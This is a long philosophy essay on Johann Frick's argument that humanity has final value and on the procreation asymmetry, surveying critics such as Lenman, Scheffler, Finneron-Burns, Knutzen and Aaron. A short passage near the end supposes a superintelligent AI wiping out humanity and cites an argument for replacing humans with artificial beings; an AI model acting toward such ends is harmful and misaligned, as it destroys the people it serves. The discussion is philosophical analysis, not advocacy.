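# Johann Frick's "On the Survival of Humanity" and the final value of humanity's continuation

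## Why it might matter that humanity survives

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist, how many people will exist and how well they will live. One of its questions is whether, and why, it matters that humanity survives for a long time. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick compares two answers. The first is that a longer future holds more happy lives, and that people have reason, other things equal, to bring about as many of those as they can. The second, which Frick defends, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that working for its survival is the fitting response to that value.

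Frick taught at Princeton when the article came out and, according to Princeton University's *Faculty members submit resignations* (2021), left in July 2021 for a post at the University of California, Berkeley. The first version of the article's argument comes at the end of the third chapter of his Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), which mostly defends the procreation asymmetry. He discussed humanity's survival there because it seemed to raise a serious objection to the asymmetry. He has continued to defend the asymmetry, notably in a 2020 article, *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry*.

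### Two beliefs that seem to clash

If a couple know that any child they conceive would suffer so badly that its life would not be worth living, nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong for them to conceive. If the child would have a good life, most people think the couple may choose either way, and that they would not be ignoring a moral reason to have the child if they stayed childless. A life's foreseeable misery is thus a strong moral reason not to create it, while its foreseeable happiness is no moral reason to create it. Jan Narveson first discussed this pair of claims in 1967, and Jeff McMahan named it the "asymmetry" in 1981. In this debate, a happy life is one worth living and a miserable life is one not worth living, whatever well-being consists in.

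Frick separates this claim about reasons from a parallel claim about value, that an extra miserable life makes the world worse but an extra happy life does not make it better. The standard opponents of both claims accept the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if its lives contain more well-being in total. On this view, an extra happy life improves the world by the amount of well-being it contains, just as giving that amount to someone already alive would. The total can also be higher in a world with an enormous number of lives barely worth living than in one with a moderate number of excellent lives, so the total view implies what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion.

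Everyday judgments mostly fit the asymmetry. The philosopher John Broome, who spent almost fifteen years arguing against it, admits that he still finds it intuitive. In a passage Frick quotes, Broome also points out that making a road safer saves some people and so allows their descendants to exist, and that the descendants' combined well-being will generally far exceed that of the people saved. Yet nobody includes the descendants when working out the value of a crash barrier.

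Extinction raises a problem for anyone who accepts the asymmetry. Humanity will end some day, at the latest when the universe does, yet many people think an early and preventable end would be among the worst things that could happen. The deaths in a nuclear war would be dreadful in themselves, but humanity could also die out quietly, with birth rates falling until nobody remained. The loss would then be mostly the lives that would have come afterwards, and the asymmetry implies that the happiness of those lives is no reason to create them. The misery of a life still counts against creating it, and any long future will contain some miserable lives.

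That last point could turn the asymmetry into a case for having no children at all. Frick replies separately with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is permissible when it falls under a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A child born with an incurably wretched condition has a complaint against a principle that permits procreation. Frick discounts the complaint by how unlikely it was that any such child would exist, and weighs it against the large and certain burden that a ban would put on would-be parents. If the reply works, it is permissible to go on having children, but it does not follow that stopping would be in any way bad. If the asymmetry implied that nothing would be bad about stopping, Frick would be ready to call this a reductio ad absurdum of the view he is defending.

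### More happy lives

The commonest explanation of why extinction matters simply gives up the asymmetry. Frick calls it the Argument from Additional Lives and finds versions of it in Jonathan Glover, Gregory Kavka, Parfit and Broome. It has five steps, the fourth of which follows from the three before it:

1. Other things equal, an additional happy life makes the world go better.
2. Other things equal, an additional miserable life makes the world go worse.
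3. If humanity lasts as long as it can, the good in the extra happy lives will exceed the bad in the extra miserable ones.
4. So the world goes better, all things considered, if humanity lasts as long as it can.
5. People have moral reason to do what makes the world go better.

It follows that people have moral reason to help humanity last as long as possible. The third step is a forecast that someone could dispute, since a future of failed harvests might hold more misery than happiness. Frick grants it because progress in medicine, farming and technology makes it a reasonable assumption, even with climate change and dwindling resources. He disputes the first step, which contradicts the asymmetry's claim about value.

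The Argument from Additional Lives implies that more people now count exactly as much as more people later, and Kavka accepts this. He imagines God choosing between a universe with one planet of *n* happy people and a universe with two such planets, everyone equally happy. Kavka strongly feels that the second planet is a reason to prefer the second universe. He thinks the question about later generations is much the same, since the extra happy people are merely elsewhere in time instead of space. If each life contains *w* units of well-being, two planets of *n* people contain 2*nw* units, the same total as one planet that lasts for two generations of *n* people.

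On the total view, as Jonathan Knutzen points out in *Unfinished Business* (2023), a universe crammed with good lives for a single generation would be better than one with a trillion generations if it contained more total well-being. Many people who dread extinction want humanity itself to go on, and a temporary boom in its numbers would not console them for its ending. James Lenman, who denies that it matters in itself whether humanity ends sooner or later, uses the same equivalence between more people at once and more generations as an objection to the total view. The objection does not refute the view, since Kavka knowingly accepts the consequence, and a defender can add that on the real Earth a sudden doubling of the population would probably make everybody worse off, so intuitions about crowding are a poor guide to a case in which everyone stays equally happy.

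### Projects that outlast their makers

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that humanity's survival matters to people alive now. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other human beings after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine learning that they will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Much of what they do would then stop making sense. Cancer researchers and social reformers work towards benefits that lie largely in the future, and people who keep up a tradition do so partly to hand it on. So even someone with no interest in the number of happy lives in the universe has a stake in there being later generations.

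Frick accepts that people's present projects give them some reason to care whether humanity survives, but he argues that this reason doesn't extend far enough into the future. A person's sense of connection with the future fades within a few generations of her death, as do the particular traditions she cares about. Some efforts to protect humanity address much more distant threats. Programmes that search for large asteroids on course for Earth, for example, guard against collisions that are very probably many centuries away, if not thousands of years. Frick argues that if there is good reason to run these programmes, it cannot come mainly from anybody's present projects.

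How fast the concern fades depends on what people are attached to. A family firm or a dialect may well be gone in three hundred years. But as Knutzen reads him, Scheffler means attachment to a whole form of human life, and he thinks that valuing something includes wanting it to be carried forward. This view sets no limit on how far into the future that wish extends.

Glover avoids the question of distance by imagining a drug that makes everybody now alive infertile, but also blissful enough to more than make up for it. He thinks it would still be wrong to let humanity die out this way, and Frick uses the case against purely self-regarding accounts. If Glover is right, something besides the interests of existing people counts against extinction, though the case does not settle what. Frick attributes the Argument from Additional Lives to Glover, among others, and on that argument the drug is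 clearly a disaster. A follower of Scheffler might also doubt that drugged contentment could compensate a researcher whose research has lost its point, and some readers may object to the drug for the sake of the people who take it.

Scheffler has since widened his account. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he adds reasons he calls attachment-independent. These are reasons to try to extend "the chain of human generations" indefinitely "under conditions conducive to human flourishing", as James Fanciullo quotes him in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024). Because these reasons come from the value of humanity itself, they would hold for a person with no attachments to the future, and they need not weaken with distance. They do not support survival under all conditions, since Scheffler wants later generations to flourish as well as exist. Frick's objection about asteroids therefore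 does not apply to this part of the account, which is also the part closest to Frick's own answer. Fanciullo groups Scheffler and Frick together as philosophers who think that something besides the welfare of future lives makes humanity's continued existence good.

### An unfinished story

To some people, human extinction would seem premature, like a death at twenty. In 1978, Jonathan Bennett denied that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them, but he still wanted humanity to continue. He felt that it would be a shame "if the story stopped soon", because it has been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours "aren't yet complete". Knutzen notes that Bennett ended up treating this feeling as an unprincipled personal preference. Michael Tooley and Kavka held versions of the same view, and Kavka also favoured having extra planets.

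An advantage of this idea over the Argument from Additional Lives is that it gives us no reason to want a larger population today, since adding people to the present generation does not help continue a story.

In his dissertation, Frick still rejects the comparison between humanity's extinction and a person's early death, using an objection borrowed from Lenman. Death at twenty cuts a life short because a human life has a natural shape, but the species has no such shape. Calling the present humanity's childhood only means that it comes early in however long humanity turns out to last. Frick adds that humanity, unlike a person, enjoys nothing and has no projects beyond those of its members, so it loses nothing when it ends.

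Knutzen revives the view without the giant person and relies much less on the story. On his account, humanity has projects with goals. Science is the main example, since it aims at a systematic understanding of nature, which people can get nearer to or fail to. Art, he thinks, is different, because one can want it to go on but it makes no sense to want it finished. Knutzen calls the value of keeping something going perpetuation-value, and the value of bringing a goal-directed project nearer to completion progress-value. Extinction is bad partly because it ends progress on projects whose goals are worth reaching.

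Knutzen uses a relay race to explain why this need not involve a super-individual. A runner can want her team to win without believing in a Team over and above the runners, and she shares in the win even if someone else crosses the line. If the race lasted several lifetimes, the same would be true of runners who died along the way. But Knutzen does not rely much on this sharing. He thinks it would be narcissistic to care about the future of science mainly for the sake of one's own tiny contribution.

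Knutzen also thinks that the value of progress does not depend on welfare. Discovering a unified theory of the physical forces would be meaningful, in his view, even if it made nobody better off, and there could be reason to choose a shorter future in which humanity reached its full cultural potential over a longer, stagnant one with more total well-being. Some unfinished tasks, such as finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, might be reasons for humanity to continue, but others are not. Feeding the hungry may be more important than launching another space probe, but it is a reason to feed whoever exists, not a reason for there to be people to feed. A defender of the asymmetry should find this distinction familiar, because it treats hunger much as the asymmetry treats happiness, as something that matters on condition that there are people.

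This avoids treating humanity as a giant person, and it appeals to goals that people really have rather than to a borrowed life cycle. Knutzen concedes that the view would give no reason to regret humanity's extinction if humans had never taken up such projects, or if they one day finished them all. Progress-value would also give no reason to regret it if another species could take over the research and complete it. Knutzen can accept these gaps because he offers the view as one part of a fuller explanation, and he is inclined to think that a life's happiness is at least a weak pro tanto reason to create it, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. Someone who holds the asymmetry in full rejects that reason, so they have fewer ways to explain why extinction would be regrettable in these cases.

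Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, in a 2020 article that Fanciullo discusses, argue instead that letting humanity die out would wrong earlier people who made grave sacrifices for posterity, since those sacrifices are worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living. Knutzen is sceptical of such debts to the dead, and his own argument doesn't rely on them.

### Wrongs to people who exist

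Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), which appeared directly before Frick's article in the same issue of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, applies Scanlon's contractualism to extinction. She considers four things that might make extinction wrong: it would prevent a great many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and harm them psychologically. For a contractualist, an objection to a principle has to be made from the standpoint of a person whom the principle would burden. Never being born burdens nobody, since there is nobody to burden, a point Frick also makes. The end of civilisation, considered purely as a loss to the universe, burdens nobody either. Finneron-Burns concludes that only the harms to existing people can make extinction wrong, and so gives up much of the belief that extinction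 would be a catastrophe.

This view can still accommodate Scheffler's observations. If people's lives would lose their purpose because they knew no one would come after them, that is a harm to them, and they can object to it. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be a terrible wrong for the same reason as any mass killing. But an extinction that everyone freely chose and that hurt no one would wrong nobody, and Glover's drug would seem to be permissible if everyone took it willingly.

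For anyone who accepts the asymmetry, this is the simplest solution because it removes the conflict. But it requires giving up a lot, including the thought that a painless end next century would be much worse than a painless end a million years from now. Frick himself uses contractualist reasoning to defend procreation, so he cannot object to Finneron-Burns starting from contractualism. But Scanlon proposed contractualism as an account of what people owe to each other, which leaves room for other kinds of moral reasons, such as reasons to save a dying language or a rare plant to which nobody has a claim. Frick thinks people have a reason of this kind to preserve humanity.

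## Frick's answer: humanity is worth preserving for its own sake

People spend millions a year protecting rare plants and animals, including some of no known scientific or aesthetic interest, and organisations around the world work to keep dwindling languages and cultures alive. Someone who does this work need not think that speaking a rare language makes anybody's life better. It is enough to think the language valuable in its own right. Frick's Argument from Final Value applies this thought to humanity in three steps:

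1. Humanity has final value.
2. Valuing a lasting thing for its own sake involves seeing reason to preserve it.
3. So each generation collectively has a pro tanto moral reason to work for humanity's survival.

The second step describes the attitude of someone who values a thing, while the third is a claim about what reasons people really have. The first step connects them because, if humanity has final value, then valuing it is the fitting response, and those who see a reason to preserve it are right.

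The reason to preserve humanity is collective. No single person can keep humanity going, and while billions of other people are having children, no couple needs to have one for humanity's sake. So a generation can have reason to ensure that another follows, even if, as the asymmetry implies, a child's expected happiness gives nobody a reason to have that child.

### Is humanity that valuable?

Frick argues for the second step but mostly asks readers to grant the first. A thing can have final value because of its internal properties or its relations to other things. A historic letter, for example, might be worth keeping for its own sake even if a perfect copy would not be. Frick says people commonly attribute final value to wonders of nature, great works of art, species, languages and cultures. He finds it extremely plausible that humanity belongs with them, given its capacities for complex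 language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history. For a detailed defence, he refers readers to the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston, who wrote in 1985 about duties to endangered species.

A utilitarian who thinks that only well-being is valuable for its own sake will reject this step, and the comparison with species and languages is unlikely to persuade her, since she denies that those are valuable for their own sake too. But people who value species and cultures for their own sake may also have doubts about humanity. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, recalls Robert Nozick's remark that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy, because the species had "lost its worthy status". Mogensen adds that humans threaten other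 valuable things. Over the last 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at least as fast as species did in the five great mass extinctions.

This is awkward for Frick, because the more final value other species have, the worse humanity's treatment of them looks. He could reply that most items on his list are capacities, which humans keep even when they behave appallingly, and that sensitivity to moral reasons allows people to recognise atrocities as such. But the capacities that make science and large-scale cooperation possible also make genocide possible. Mogensen thinks that only things valuable on the whole merit this kind of concern. If he is right, a list of humanity's good features cannot establish the first step by itself.

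### Cherishing and savouring

For the second step, Frick draws on a remark in Scheffler's 2007 article on immigration and culture. Scheffler asks what it would mean to value things but, in general, to see no reason "to sustain them or retain them or preserve them". If a woman said she valued old churches but did not care whether any would be standing next year, people would wonder what she meant.

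The political philosopher G. A. Cohen made a related point in an unpublished draft that Frick quotes. A thing with final value is worth cherishing, and anyone who regards a thing as worth cherishing sees some reason to regret its destruction. Cohen observes that a person can sensibly decide to value something she acquires until something better comes along, but she cannot decide to *cherish* it on those terms, although she might correctly predict that her feelings will change. People who value a thing only for its usefulness have no reason to mind if something equally useful replaces it.

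In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes the attitude as a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He distinguishes valuing a thing as the particular thing it is from valuing it because of one's special relation to it, as someone might treasure a grandmother's watch. Frick needs the first kind of valuing, since he thinks personal ties to the future fade too soon.

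Some valuable things cannot last, however well people care for them. Christine Korsgaard pointed out to Frick in conversation that the fitting response to a concert is not to try to preserve it. Frick therefore restricts the second step to things that can survive for long periods with adequate care, such as persons, objects, species and languages. He suggests that people cherish such things and savour ephemeral ones.

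But the ability to last may not be enough. Mogensen, discussing artistic excellence, suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's film career would arguably have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. A career can last for decades, and one can value it for its own sake without wanting it to be longer. Frick's best reply is probably that human history has no natural shape, a claim he already accepts from Lenman. A career can be complete, and what comes afterwards can spoil it. If humanity is more like a language than a career, there is no point at which it would be better for it to stop. This reply will be less convincing to anyone who thinks human history has a peak and a decline.

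How closely valuing is tied to preserving is also unclear. In his dissertation, Frick calls the link conceptual but adds that it may hold only in normal circumstances. In 2018 Scheffler wrote more cautiously of "something approaching a conceptual connection". Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, shares the intuition that an existing valuable thing sometimes deserves preservation over an equal or better replacement, but he finds problems with explaining this by the attitude of valuing and prefers another explanation. Frick's conclusion follows as long as a concern for survival is part of the fitting response to things like humanity, even if some acts of valuing don't include a wish to preserve. His main evidence that this concern is fitting is the practice of protecting species and languages.

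### Why not more rhinos?

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) defends his indifference to the timing of extinction against the thought that human beings have final value, so that it is good for them to go on existing as long as possible. He compares humanity to the white rhinoceros. He is not sure it matters how many white rhinos there are at any one time. If what matters is that the kind exists, a modest herd is enough. But if adding rhinos alongside the living ones makes nothing better, he cannot see why adding them afterwards should. He thinks the same is true of humanity. Language and moral sensitivity are no reason to want more people now, so he asks why they should be a reason to want more later.

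Frick agrees that a larger herd is not better in itself. He thinks Lenman wrongly assumes that the only way to respond to final value is to promote it, which means bringing about as much of it as possible. We can also protect what we value, which means keeping in existence something that is already there, or we can respect, cherish or savour it. None of these responses commits us to wanting more instances of it. Frick's example is Aboriginal culture in Australia. Valuing it for its own sake means wanting it to continue to have members, but does not imply that the world would be better if it had as many members as possible.

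Suppose a species could have a thousand animals in each of a hundred generations, or a hundred thousand animals in one generation and none after that. The totals are equal, so someone who only wants as many animals as possible has no reason to prefer either history, but someone who wants to protect the species will strongly prefer the first. Frick borrows Lenman's terms, in which the species is a universal and each animal is an instantiation of it. He says people should care about the universal's "ongoing instantiation", not the number of instantiations. Numbers can still matter as a means, since a single epidemic could kill a whole herd of ten. For the same reason, someone who wants to protect humanity might want people to settle a second planet as a safeguard, not for the additional lives.

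Frick includes the word "ongoing" to answer another of Lenman's objections. It may be wonderful that the world contains jazz, but hardly anyone regrets that there was none in the sixteenth century. If humanity's value were a reason to want humans to exist at any given time, people should regret that there were none in the age of the dinosaurs. Frick agrees that this would be absurd, but he thinks it follows only if final value is something to spread as widely as possible over space and time. A wish for something to survive is about the future of a thing that exists, so it does not extend to the time before that thing began.

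Frick compares this with people's concern for their own lives. A woman can be indifferent to not having existed five years before her birth and still be terrified of not existing five years from now. The comparison shows that the attitude is familiar and coherent, but not that it is justified. Lucretius, the Roman poet, used nearly the same pair of facts to argue that fear of death is a mistake. Protecting humanity also makes sense only once humanity exists, so Frick's argument would have given a god in an empty universe no reason to create people. This fits with his defence of the asymmetry, where he argues that reasons to make people happy also depend on those people existing.

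Someone who ranks whole outcomes by their value might try to adopt Frick's idea. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that a consequentialist can explain many of Cohen's examples by treating features such as historical significance as sources of final value. Mogensen likewise sees no reason why a ranking of possible worlds could not give weight to how long valuable things last. Such a ranking would fit the rhino example, because it would favour a long-lived species over a crowded generation. The jazz example is harder to fit. If longevity is good, humanity could have had more of it by starting a million years earlier, and the ranking, unlike Frick's version, would need a special rule to ignore those years.

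### Replacing the trees

In *‘Humanity’*, which came after her article on contractualism, Finneron-Burns objects to Frick's remark that cherishing and protecting a thing do not commit anyone to wanting more instances of it. She argues that there cannot be more instances of humanity, since even separate populations on different planets would together make up one humanity, so the remark must be about individual humans. But if respecting the value of humans never commits anyone to creating more of them, people could fully respect that value while letting humanity die out. Frick has told her that he does not intend this implication.

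Finneron-Burns illustrates the problem with the Great Sphinx of Giza. People can value the Sphinx and want it to last without wanting more sphinxes. But humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which will disappear unless new trees replace the old ones. Protecting a forest therefore requires new trees, though not new forests. If humanity is instead something over and above the people in it, she thinks Frick needs to explain how it could continue without new people.

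Frick has a good answer, and most of it is already in the Aboriginal example. He says there that protecting the culture means ensuring that it continues to have members, so he already treats it like a forest. He denies that more members are always better, but a culture can still need some. The asymmetry is also consistent with this, since a generation could have reason to have children because humanity would otherwise end, regardless of what, if anything, the children's happiness adds. He therefore doesn't need to explain how humanity could continue without new people.

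The number of people needed is vague. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives a range of 150 to 40,000 for the smallest population with enough genetic diversity for the species to persist, and keeping up the sciences and the arts would presumably take many more. But people can protect forests even though it is vague how many trees make a forest. A harder case for Frick is a population so small that humanity's survival depends on a few couples. The collective reason would then apply to them personally, as a reason to have a child for the sake of humanity. Some people may find that motive uncomfortable, although parents commonly have children partly for reasons of their own, and Frick accepts those reasons as legitimate.

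### What has to survive

Frick does not think it is enough for members of the species to go on existing. He imagines humans who lay eggs and then die without trace before the eggs hatch, so that each generation grows up knowing nothing of the one before. The species survives, but without relationships between parents and children, traditions or a sense of history, much of what gives humanity its value would be gone. In the article he leaves open what humanity's survival consists in, and so also whether posthumans, descendants very different from present people, would count as continuing it.

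Finneron-Burns looks for an answer in cases where extinction and the end of humanity seem not to coincide. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can stay alive and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. She expects most people to think that humanity is over in both cases, even though some humans are left. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life, for example under a totalitarian world government. In the last, humans are gone, but machines carry on thinking, making discoveries and enjoying themselves. These machines might be uploads (human minds copied from brains into computers) or conscious artificial intelligence.

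She proposes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity ends in all four cases. This conclusion is least natural for the wretched world, where billions of people might still be talking, reasoning and bringing up children. Frick can say more simply that humanity survives in that world but the reason to prolong it no longer holds.

Frick disagrees most sharply with other writers about the machines. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and he sees no reason to think that the biological species is what people have reason to value. Toby Ord, the author of *The Precipice*, normally uses the word to mean human beings, because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, but he says it should also cover any new kinds of moral agents that humans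 give rise to. Under both definitions, intelligent machines could continue humanity. Finneron-Burns thinks that a future with intelligent life but no humans is no better than human extinction.

A machine could in principle use language, respond to moral reasons and compose music, so Frick's list of what makes humanity special might seem to support Bostrom's view. Finneron-Burns accepts that anyone who insists on human bodies has to explain why they matter. She suggests an idea from Bernard Williams, that it might make no difference to the universe who does these things but it matters to humans that humans do them. This is a personal tie in Cohen's sense, so it could not give a reason to people who don't feel it, which Frick's final value is supposed to do.

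Cohen's other idea serves Frick better. If humanity is worth cherishing as the particular thing it is, then a replacement with equal or greater capacities does not make up for its loss. Frick could then resist Derek Shiller's argument that people should engineer humanity's extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. He would not have to show that humans are better than the machines, or that the machines' lives would have no value.

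That still leaves the question of how much humanity can change before it is no longer the same thing. Mogensen thinks someone with Cohen's outlook would naturally judge this by mental and physical similarity to people now, which would exclude radically alien descendants. But he also describes billions of minds emulated from scans of human brains, with psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours, and he expects many people to think this very different from extinction. He mentions that we could also consider how the change came about, and whether the new values developed from the old ones for good reasons. Frick's egg-laying humans give some support to considering history as well as similarity. Each generation could be exactly like present people in body and mind, but something important would still be missing because nothing passes from one generation to the next.

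The choice of definition also affects what counts as extinction. Torres points out that if a superintelligent AI wiped people out, Bostrom's definition would imply that humanity had survived, since the AI would be intelligent life from Earth. Two people could therefore agree that human extinction must not happen while one works to create the successors that the other dreads. If Frick follows Cohen, he can say that an AI that killed everyone had destroyed what people had reason to protect, however good its science and music were. Descendants who became posthuman gradually, while keeping human traditions and remembering where they came from, would have a much better claim to be the same humanity.

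## Does an extra happy life make the world better?

Someone could accept the Argument from Final Value and agree with Frick that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, but also want a long future because every extra happy life improves the world. Frick rejects this second reason, so he has to explain what is wrong with the first step of the Argument from Additional Lives.

Kavka defends that step by comparing future people with present ones. Everyone agrees that present people's lives are valuable. Future people's lives will also have whatever makes present lives valuable, so Kavka concludes that it is good for those future lives to come about.

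Frick can agree that future people's lives will be as valuable as ours once those people exist, but he denies that this is a reason to create them. Kavka's conclusion follows only if we assume what Frick, in his dissertation, calls the Transfer Thesis, which says that if there is reason to increase some value among those who already exist, there is also reason to increase it by creating more individuals who will have it. Frick thinks this is false of most values. People have strong reasons to treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to have children so that more people will treat one another justly. If justice worked like that, no society could be perfectly just, because it could always become more just by adding people.

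### Promises and children

Frick compares our reasons to make people happy to our reasons to keep promises. Suppose a man is deciding whether to promise his neighbour that he will walk her dog tomorrow. If he knows he won't be able to, he has a reason not to promise, but knowing that he will be able to is not a reason to promise. Once he has promised, though, he has a reason to turn up. In Frick's *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), as in the dissertation, the reasons to make people happy depend on those people existing, just as the reason to walk the dog depends on the promise. Frick finds the pattern outside morality too. Lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest, but having one is not a reason to climb it.

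Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, replies that someone who wants to bring about as much good as possible can accept everything Frick says about promises. If a woman is going to bring her friend cookies anyway, promising to do so first makes nothing better. Breaking a promise is bad, but making and keeping one usually adds nothing good. A happy life does add something good, at least for the person who lives it. So the promising case gives us no reason to think that well-being differs from other goods that people should bring about.

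Aaron replies similarly to the example of justice. Perhaps injustice is bad and justice is only its absence, in which case creating just people adds nothing. Or perhaps justice is valuable because it makes people's lives better. Then the claim that nobody has reason to create just people is an instance of the claim that nobody has reason to create happy people, so it cannot be independent evidence for that broader claim.

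The analogies show that a reason can depend on a condition without being a reason to bring that condition about. But these replies seem right that the analogies don't prove that reasons to make people happy work this way.

### The conditional principle

Frick also uses conditional reasons to derive both halves of the asymmetry from a single principle, and the wording matters. Suppose the principle were "If I create a person, I have a reason to make her life worth living". Nobody would have this reason until they had created someone, so it could not be a reason against creating a miserable child. Frick therefore puts the condition inside the thing there is reason to do:

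*I have a moral reason to see to it that, if I create a person, her life is worth living.*

Philosophers call this a wide-scope conditional reason, because "I have a reason" governs the whole if-sentence. The only way to act against it is to create someone whose life is not worth living. A person can comply by creating someone who has a good life or by creating nobody. Frick adds two rules, adapted from Patricia Greenspan, for anyone who has a reason to see to it that, if she does *p*, she does *q*. If she can no longer avoid doing *p*, she has a reason to do *q*. If she cannot do *q*, she has a reason not to do *p*. He then applies the principle and the rules as follows:

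1. A couple know that any child they conceive will have a disease so terrible that nothing could make its life worth living. Since they cannot give the child a life worth living, they have a reason not to create it. This is the first half of the asymmetry.
2. Another couple know that their child would be happy. They will comply with the principle whether or not they have the child, so neither rule gives them a reason to have it. This is the second half.
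3. If they do have the child, they can no longer avoid having created it, and they now have a reason to make its life worth living.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider this more plausible than earlier accounts, but they argue that the conditional principle does not satisfactorily explain the asymmetry. The principle doesn't give the couple a reason to have a happy child, but that doesn't mean they have none. Similarly, a sign that forbids parking on Sundays does not show that parking is allowed on Mondays. A utilitarian could accept Frick's principle and add a separate reason to create happy people.

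The principle is also too easy to comply with. A couple do what it gives them strong reason to do whether they have a happy child or remain childless. Defenders of the asymmetry usually mean that there is no reason either way, not that there are strong reasons on both sides. Frick could avoid this by making the reason comparative, a reason to comply with the principle rather than violate it. The reason would then not apply to a couple whose child would certainly be happy, because they cannot violate the principle. But this fix also leaves open whether they have some other reason to have the child.

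Aaron illustrates the gap with a rival principle, on which we have a reason to make it *false* that, if we create a person, we fail to make her happy. We can do this only by creating someone and making her happy. Frick might object that this is just an instruction to create happy people, phrased as a conditional. But his own principle is likewise just an instruction not to create miserable people, phrased as a conditional, so logic alone gives us no reason to prefer either principle.

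Frick anticipates part of this. He says in the dissertation that relying on such a lopsided principle would beg the question unless one first argued, on other grounds, that a child's expected happiness is no reason to create the child. So his case for the second half of the asymmetry rests on that other argument.

### Why happiness might need someone to matter to

Frick starts from the idea that well-being matters because people matter, and not the other way round. He holds that people matter because of properties they have, such as being able to act for reasons and choose their own ends, and someone who never exists has no properties. So if a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, nobody in the resulting world has a moral status that would make the missing happiness a matter of concern. If there had been a reason to create the child, ignoring it would have been a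 matter of concern, so Frick concludes that there was none.

In *Against Conditional Beneficence*, Richard Yetter Chappell objects that Frick conflates two distinctions. One is between caring about individuals and caring about how good the world is. The other is between reasons that depend on a person's existence and reasons that can favour bringing her into existence. A reason can be directed at an individual without depending on her existence. For example, a couple might want to have a child for the sake of the good life the child would have, without thinking about improving the universe.

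The objection is fair where Frick relies on the idea that it is unattractive to treat people as mere containers for well-being. A reader can reject that attitude and still think there is reason to create happy people. But Frick does address this position when he discusses the principle that people should produce the greatest total benefit, counting being created as a benefit. Following McMahan, he accepts that coming into existence can be good for a person, although never existing would not have been worse for her. He thinks the principle rests on a mistaken view of why people have reason to benefit one another, and his argument about moral status is meant to show this.

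That argument seems to prove too much. If a child is never born, nobody exists to be spared misery, just as nobody exists to miss out on happiness. Frick replies that the miserable child does exist in the world where the couple create it, and its misery there is a reason against bringing that world about. But the happy child also exists in the world where its parents create it, and its happiness matters there, so it is unclear why that happiness is not a reason for bringing that world about. Bykvist and Campbell conclude that Frick can explain the asymmetry only by relying on a further asymmetry, which he leaves unexplained and which in effect reaffirms the first.

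This is the most damaging of the criticisms, though it does not show that the asymmetry is false. Frick does not claim to have a decisive argument against people who reject the asymmetry. He relies on most people finding it plausible. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell (2016) argues that it loses its appeal on reflection, and that any similar beliefs worth keeping follow from more familiar moral principles. Dean Spears tested the intuition experimentally, and nearly three-quarters of his participants said there was reason to create people just because they would be happy. Aaron, who reports the result, thinks that confounding factors make it invalid. If the intuition is less common than philosophers suppose, Frick has even more need to explain it.

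### Choosing between two possible children

One possible explanation is that a miserable person can complain about having been created, while someone who would have been happy but was never created cannot complain. This gives the right answer when people choose whether to have a child, but fails when they choose which child to have, a difficulty that Parfit called the non-identity problem.

In the lists below, each place belongs to one possible person, the number is her lifetime well-being, and Ω means that she never exists:

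- P = (5, 3, Ω)
- Q = (5, Ω, 5)

The first person exists either way, and has a moderately happy child in P and a different, happier child in Q. If she chooses P, nobody can complain. She is no worse off, her child has a good life and would otherwise not have existed, and the happier child does not exist. Yet nearly everyone thinks she has a strong moral reason to choose Q if doing so requires no sacrifice from her.

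Frick shows that other defences of the asymmetry have trouble here too. Most of them restrict whose well-being counts. If only people who exist now count, neither child's happiness gives her a reason to choose Q, and there is not even a reason to avoid creating a miserable child. If only people who will actually exist count, then choosing P means the happier child does not count. This second view also has an odd result when someone must create either J, who will suffer for 25 years, or K, who will suffer for 50. Whichever person she creates, only that person's suffering counts, so she should have created the other.

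Frick avoids these results because he does not exclude anyone's well-being. The conditional principle alone gives no reason to prefer Q, since both children would have lives worth living. So he adds that, when choosing which of two people to create, there is reason to choose the one whose life would meet the standard more fully. This reason to choose Q over P is not a reason to have a child in the first place.

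To show that he did not invent this addition just to solve the problem, Frick gives an example about pay. An employer could hire either of two workers for the same money. Both would be adequately paid even after tax, but one would lose far more of her wages to it. Frick thinks the employer should prefer the worker who would keep more, even if hiring either would do the same amount of good. Aaron suspects that readers agree because they dislike greedy governments. In his version, one graphic designer would take home $4,000 and the other $5,000. Both would buy the same computer, which costs $2,000 in the first designer's country and $3,000 in the second's, leaving each with $2,000. In Aaron's experience, people then say that it doesn't matter whom you hire.

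Frick could answer that whether pay is adequate depends on what it buys, which would make the two designers equally well paid. This would save his principle from the counterexample, but he would still need a case outside procreation to support the principle.

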